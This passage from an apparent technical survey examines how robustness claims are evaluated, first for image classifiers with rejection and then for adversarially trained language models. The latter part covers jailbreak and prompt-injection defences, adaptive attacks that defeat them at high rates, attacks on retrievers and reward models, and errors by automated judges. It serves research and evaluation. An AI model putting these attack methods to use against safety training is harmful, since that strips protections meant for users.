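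Tests on whole batches need a separate score. Zhou and colleagues attacked their own batch test at 4/255, and at a false-alarm rate of 5% it still detected 82% of attacked batches of ten images and 99.8% of batches of twenty. When they attacked one of its two components on its own, that component's detection rate fell from 100% to 19% with ten images. Every image in these batches was adversarial. In a separate experiment with ordinary PGD and batches of 50, the detection rate fell to 35% when 80% of the images were clean, so an attacker could also avoid detection by sending altered images rarely.

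### Adversarial training that relies on rejection

Most of these detectors protect classifiers without adversarial training. When Yun and colleagues added theirs to an adversarially trained classifier, robust accuracy under the weighted-sum attack at 8/255 was 93.32% to 93.57%, compared with 20.72% to 23.39% before. These figures again cover only images that the classifier first got right. If its clean accuracy were 85%, the surviving images would be about 79% of the total, or at least 74% after subtracting up to five points for rejected clean images. The implied classifier's accuracy at 4/255 would be no higher than the 79% in Tramèr's comparison, so the claim is plausible. However, the attack used the same three weights and was again strongest at the largest.

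Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, build rejection into the training itself. Standard adversarial training teaches a model to give the correct label with high confidence everywhere within ε. Just outside that region, the model has learned nothing in particular and may be confidently wrong. Stutz and colleagues instead teach it to become less certain as the perturbation grows, and reject any image on which its highest probability is below a threshold. For K classes, the target probabilities during training are a mixture of the correct label and an even spread:

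$$\tilde{y} = \lambda\, y + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

With ten classes and ρ = 10, the target for the correct class is 100% on a clean image, 41% at a tenth of ε, and 10.1% at half of ε. At ε it is 10%, the same as for every other class. The hope is that the model's confidence also stays low for perturbations larger than ε and in other norms, which were not used in training, and Stutz and colleagues report that it does. Their model, trained only on ℓ∞ examples, was more robust than a model with standard adversarial training to larger ℓ∞ perturbations and to ℓ2, ℓ1 and ℓ0 attacks, and it was more accurate on clean images.

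They explain the better clean accuracy with two points that lie exactly ε apart and belong to different classes. If one class makes up 70% of the data, standard adversarial training has to give both points the same label and gets the other 30% wrong. The calibrated model can be confident at each point and unsure in between. This is the same factor of two that Tramèr found, because a classifier can protect each point only up to half the distance between them, while a system that rejects inputs can protect each point over almost the full distance.

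An evaluator can't test such a model with a standard attack. PGD with cross-entropy lowers the probability of the correct class, and on this model it tends to find images where all classes are about equally likely. The threshold rejects those images, so the attack seems to fail. Stutz and colleagues therefore maximized the highest probability of any wrong class, since raising it can both change the label and get the image past the threshold. They also used this objective in training. For testing, they ran seven attacks per norm, with up to 50 restarts and 5,000 iterations, and kept the worst result for each image. AutoAttack stops on an image as soon as the label is wrong, even if the model's confidence is far below the threshold. Applying the threshold to its images afterward would overstate the model's robustness, and ignoring the threshold would understate it.

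Their scoring also differs from Tramèr's. They set the threshold to reject at most 1% of the clean images that the model labels correctly, then measure accuracy on the images that remain. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly, and the threshold rejects nine of those and 60 of the 100 errors. Accuracy on the remaining 931 images is 95.7%. Tramèr's definition divides the 891 remaining correct answers by all 1,000 images and gives 89.1%, which, unlike 95.7%, can be compared directly with the accuracy of a classifier that answers every time.

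Even robust accuracy with detection counts any rejection of an altered image as a complete success. A standard adversarially trained model is trained to label such an image correctly, while the calibrated model is trained to reject it. An attacker who only wants to stop the system from answering could therefore succeed against the calibrated model with perturbations that the standard model would withstand. Where that matters, evaluators should also report the share of attacked images that the system still labels correctly.

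## Claims about adversarially trained language models

An attacker can slightly change every value in an image, but a language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), which an attacker can only replace or leave unchanged. Developers still train language models on attacks and report low attack success rates, so evaluators need another way to specify which alterations such a claim covers.

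### What replaces ε

The closest equivalent of ε is the number of characters or words that the attacker edits. A few typing errors in a long document are a small perturbation in the ordinary sense. But deleting a single word, such as "not", can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so a small number of edits doesn't guarantee that the correct answer stays the same.

An attacker may also add tokens to a text without altering the original. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, append 10 tokens in two of their attacks and 25 in a third. This is a small change to a long text, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten. The added tokens must not change the correct answer. Howe and colleagues designed two of their tasks to guarantee this and checked random samples by hand for the others.

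Distance in embedding space most resembles ε. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and an attacker with access to the model can shift those numbers within an ℓ2 limit. The shift can be mathematically small, but most shifted embeddings match no token, so nobody could type them. Some researchers also drop the limit. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) set the radius to ten million during training, so only the number of steps restricts the attack.

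The number of attempts measures attack effort and does not limit the size of the change. It can affect the measured success rate because language models often choose their words partly at random. Suppose a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer on each attempt. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) tries each prompt five times and averages the results, which would give a success rate of about 1%. Hu and colleagues count a success if any attempt works, and some of their attacks make 1,000 attempts, which would give a rate of almost 100%.

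Many claims about language models concern jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful answers it should refuse. The attacker may rewrite the whole request, so the change doesn't have to be small by any of these measures. Hu and colleagues defend this by arguing that a model should not give a harmful answer to any prompt. That is a reasonable goal, but claiming to meet it is much broader than claiming to resist small perturbations.

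### Training on attack text or internal representations

*MixAT* (2025) describes a training objective that several methods share. Let x̂ be an attacked prompt, ŷ a harmful answer and y_s a safe one. Developers choose the model's parameters θ to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(\hat y\mid \hat x)-\log P_\theta(y_s\mid \hat x)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term makes the harmful answer less likely, and the second makes the safe one more likely. The last term uses ordinary prompts x and answers y to keep the model useful. The attacker tries to find the x̂ that makes the harmful answer most likely.

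The methods differ in how they produce x̂. R2D2 trains on text from GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose tokens to append. Training a model with seven billion parameters this way takes more than 100 GPU-hours. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) takes less compute because it perturbs the embeddings, much as image training perturbs pixels. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the model's hidden-layer activations. MixAT rewords the request and then perturbs the embeddings of the reworded version.

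The developers of MixAT claimed that at least one of their attacks succeeded on fewer than 20% of harmful requests, compared with more than 50% for earlier defenses. These are some of their results for Zephyr-7B, in percent. The last column shows how often the model answered harmless requests that resemble harmful ones:

| Training | GCG | Persuasive rewording | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
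|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 87.5 | 100 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| CAT, released model | 5.0 | 40.0 | 70.0 | 50.8 |
| LAT, better of two versions | 20.0 | 30.0 | 52.5 | 38.4 |
| MixAT | 12.5 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 |

R2D2 withstands GCG, the attack it was trained on, but fails against reworded prompts. MixAT was trained on reworded prompts and does best against them. Readers need the last column as much as they need a detector's false-positive rate.

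The same paper reports an exception to the claim about earlier defenses. On Llama3-8B, at least one attack succeeded against the released LAT model on only 40% of requests. The sample also appears to be small, since every success rate is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests 40 requests. MixAT's 15% would then be six requests, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 29%.

### A retriever under light and heavy search

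Attacks on text-scoring models can be evaluated without deciding what counts as harmful. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) study three kinds: retrievers, which search a collection for passages relevant to a query; rerankers, which reorder the passages found; and reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during training. To test a retriever, they edit an irrelevant passage and count the attack as a success if that passage then ranks first among 8.8 million.

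They trained one retriever on simple edits, such as inserted characters and swapped words, penalizing it whenever an edited passage scored higher than the original. They then attacked it with the same kinds of edits, using beam search. At each step, this search tries several variants of the best versions so far, called beams, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The table shows attack success rates in percent:

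| Search | Variants scored per passage, at most | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light: 8 beams, 8 variants each, 128 steps | 8,192 | 72.16 | 9.28 |
| Heavy: 16 beams, 16 variants each, 512 steps | 131,072 | 99.66 | 78.01 |

Adversarial training appears to prevent 87% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed under the light search, but it prevents only 22% under the heavy search. The percentages match whole numbers out of 291 passages, so successes against the adversarially trained retriever rose from 27 to 227.

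However, the heavy search scores 16 times as many variants, and its extra steps allow up to four times as many edits. Part of the rise therefore comes from allowing larger perturbations, as if an evaluator had raised ε and attack effort together. Running the wider search with a limit of 128 edits would separate the two effects.

Tamber and colleagues also report the average number of steps before an attack succeeds, counting each failure as 512 steps. Under the heavy search, this average rose from 62.7 for the ordinary retriever to 263 for the adversarially trained one. The training made the attack harder, which the 78% success rate alone does not show. Step counts, like the distances from a minimum-norm attack, still distinguish models when most attacks succeed.

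Resistance to edits did not carry over to inserted text. When Tamber and colleagues inserted unrelated sentences into relevant passages, an ordinary reranker gave the altered passage a higher score 21.1% of the time. The rate was 23.0% after training on simple edits, 20.1% after training on perturbed embeddings, and 0.2% after training on inserted sentences.

### Re-evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defenses for language models, including three that train on attacks. Two of the three, MetaSecAlign and StruQ, defend against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. The third, Circuit Breakers, defends against jailbreaks. MetaSecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks, but an adaptive search raised the rate to 96% in a test based on 80 scenarios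 from the same benchmark. Another adaptive attack succeeded in every case tested against StruQ and on 100% of harmful requests against Circuit Breakers.

For StruQ and Circuit Breakers, the researchers gave an attacking model 32 sessions of five tries for each case and updated it between sessions. They deliberately set no tight limit on computation and checked the successful attacks by hand. But they describe all three defenses as training on weak attacks or attacks prepared in advance. They note that in image research, only training that keeps generating new attacks against the current model has worked, so these results do not settle how well CAT or LAT performs.

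Hu and colleagues tested those methods on 100 harmful requests. A model called StrongREJECT scored each answer from 0 to 1, and an attack succeeded if any answer scored above 0.5. These are attack success rates for Llama3-8B, in percent:

| Training | GCG | 1,000 randomly altered prompts | 1,000 answers to the unaltered prompt | Prompts from a diffusion model | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
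| None | 39 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 |
| CAT | 4 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| LAT | 9 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 |
| Circuit Breakers | 3 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 |
| DAT | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 |

The attack that defeats most of these models uses a set of 1,024 prompts from a diffusion language model, which can generate prompts to fit a given answer. Without that column, CAT and LAT would look nearly as robust as their developers hoped. ("Any attack" also includes one that the table leaves out, in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt.)

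Hu and colleagues developed DAT themselves, and its 36% figure needs some caution because DAT applies CAT to prompts from the same diffusion model that supplies the strongest attack. When they trained on those prompts without perturbing embeddings, that attack succeeded on only 23% of requests, but randomly altered prompts succeeded on 88%. DAT may likewise be weaker against an attack designed for it.

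As with images, the attack success rate depends on which inputs are counted. The undefended model gave harmful answers to 33 of the 100 unaltered requests, and these count as attack successes. Howe and colleagues avoid this by counting only requests that the model refused before the attack.

### When the judge is wrong

An open-ended answer has no correct label to compare it with, so evaluators usually use another language model to judge whether it is harmful. If the judge wrongly flags harmless answers, the tested model looks less robust than it is, so its measured robustness is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on its true robustness.

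*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automatic judges with 6,642 human labels. The researchers ran five attacks on four models and kept only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, using the same 0.5 cutoff as Hu and colleagues. Human labelers considered only 1,437 of these answers (22%) harmful, even though they counted an attempt to comply as harmful whether or not the instructions were correct. The paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but its counts and its description of the scores support the 22% figure.

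Four other judges then did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these answers. The selection left out every answer that StrongREJECT had rated safe, and most of those are plain refusals that are easy to judge, so the result does not show that judges are wrong half the time in ordinary use. The omission also means that the study cannot measure how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed.

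False alarms do more damage when an attack makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, and the errors are independent, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. In one comparison in the study, random alteration with many attempts looked like the best attack, but it ranked last after a correction for false alarms.

The correction multiplies the attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. With a precision of 25%, a reported success rate of 80% becomes 20%. This suits a test that stops at the first flagged answer. If a test collects five independent flagged answers to the same request, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, so multiplying by 25% would lower the success rate too much. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each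 request.

False alarms probably do not explain all of Hu and colleagues' results. StrongREJECT flagged none of the CAT model's 100,000 answers to randomly altered prompts, so it rarely mistakes this model's refusals for harmful answers. The diffusion model's prompts may draw out different answers that are harder to judge, and only human labels could confirm the 88%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not test adversarially trained models, but it warns that Circuit Breakers, which can produce meaningless text, may cause judges to make more errors.

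Evaluators should also report exactly how they set up the judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that a judge's resistance to manipulation depends heavily on its model and the wording of its instructions.

### When the edits change the meaning

The text-scoring tests define success clearly, but they assume that irrelevant passages and bad answers remain so after the text is changed. In one of Tamber and colleagues' examples, the query is whether caffeine is a narcotic, and the original passage is about trees. After 113 word swaps, the passage mentions coffee, craving and stimulation. It still doesn't answer the query, but it is no longer completely unrelated.

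A reward-model example is more doubtful. The original answer explains how to build a generator of racial slurs. After 195 swaps, it warns in broken English that such content is dangerous and illegal. The reward model then scores it higher than a proper refusal. That is still a mistake, but part of the rise in score may be deserved. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that some single swaps may fit the context and justify a small increase in score.

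Rewording can cause the same problem in jailbreak tests, since an attack may turn a harmful request into a milder one. The labelers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* saw the original request alongside each answer, which helps reveal such changes. For classifiers and text-scoring models, evaluators can have people relabel a sample of the successful edits, as Bartoldson and colleagues did for images.

### Which lessons from images apply

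Language models, like image models, need to be tested with several kinds of attack, not just the one used in training. R2D2 and the rerankers both resisted familiar attacks but failed against others. Adaptive attacks matter at least as much for language models as for image models, given how far Nasr and colleagues' results differ from the original claims.

Evaluations also need to report results at several levels of attack effort, but there is less evidence that these results level off as effort increases. Howe and colleagues found that the attack success rate rose smoothly with computation, even against adversarially trained classifiers. When attacker and defender both doubled their computation, the attacker gained an advantage. Larger models reduced this advantage, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders might eventually come out ahead, though this extrapolates beyond the models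 they tested.

Comparing gradient-based with gradient-free attacks is a poor check for gradient masking in language models. Gradient-based attacks on these models are often weak because they have to convert small changes in embeddings back into whole tokens. Nasr and colleagues generally recommend attacks that work directly on text. People can do better than automated attacks. On a selected set of defenses and scenarios, the team's automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while more than 500 people in a competition collectively succeeded every time.

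Language models therefore have no equivalent of AutoAttack. Results on text classifiers also do not show how well a training method will protect a chatbot. For example, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports better robustness for classifiers built from language models and leaves open-ended answers to later work.
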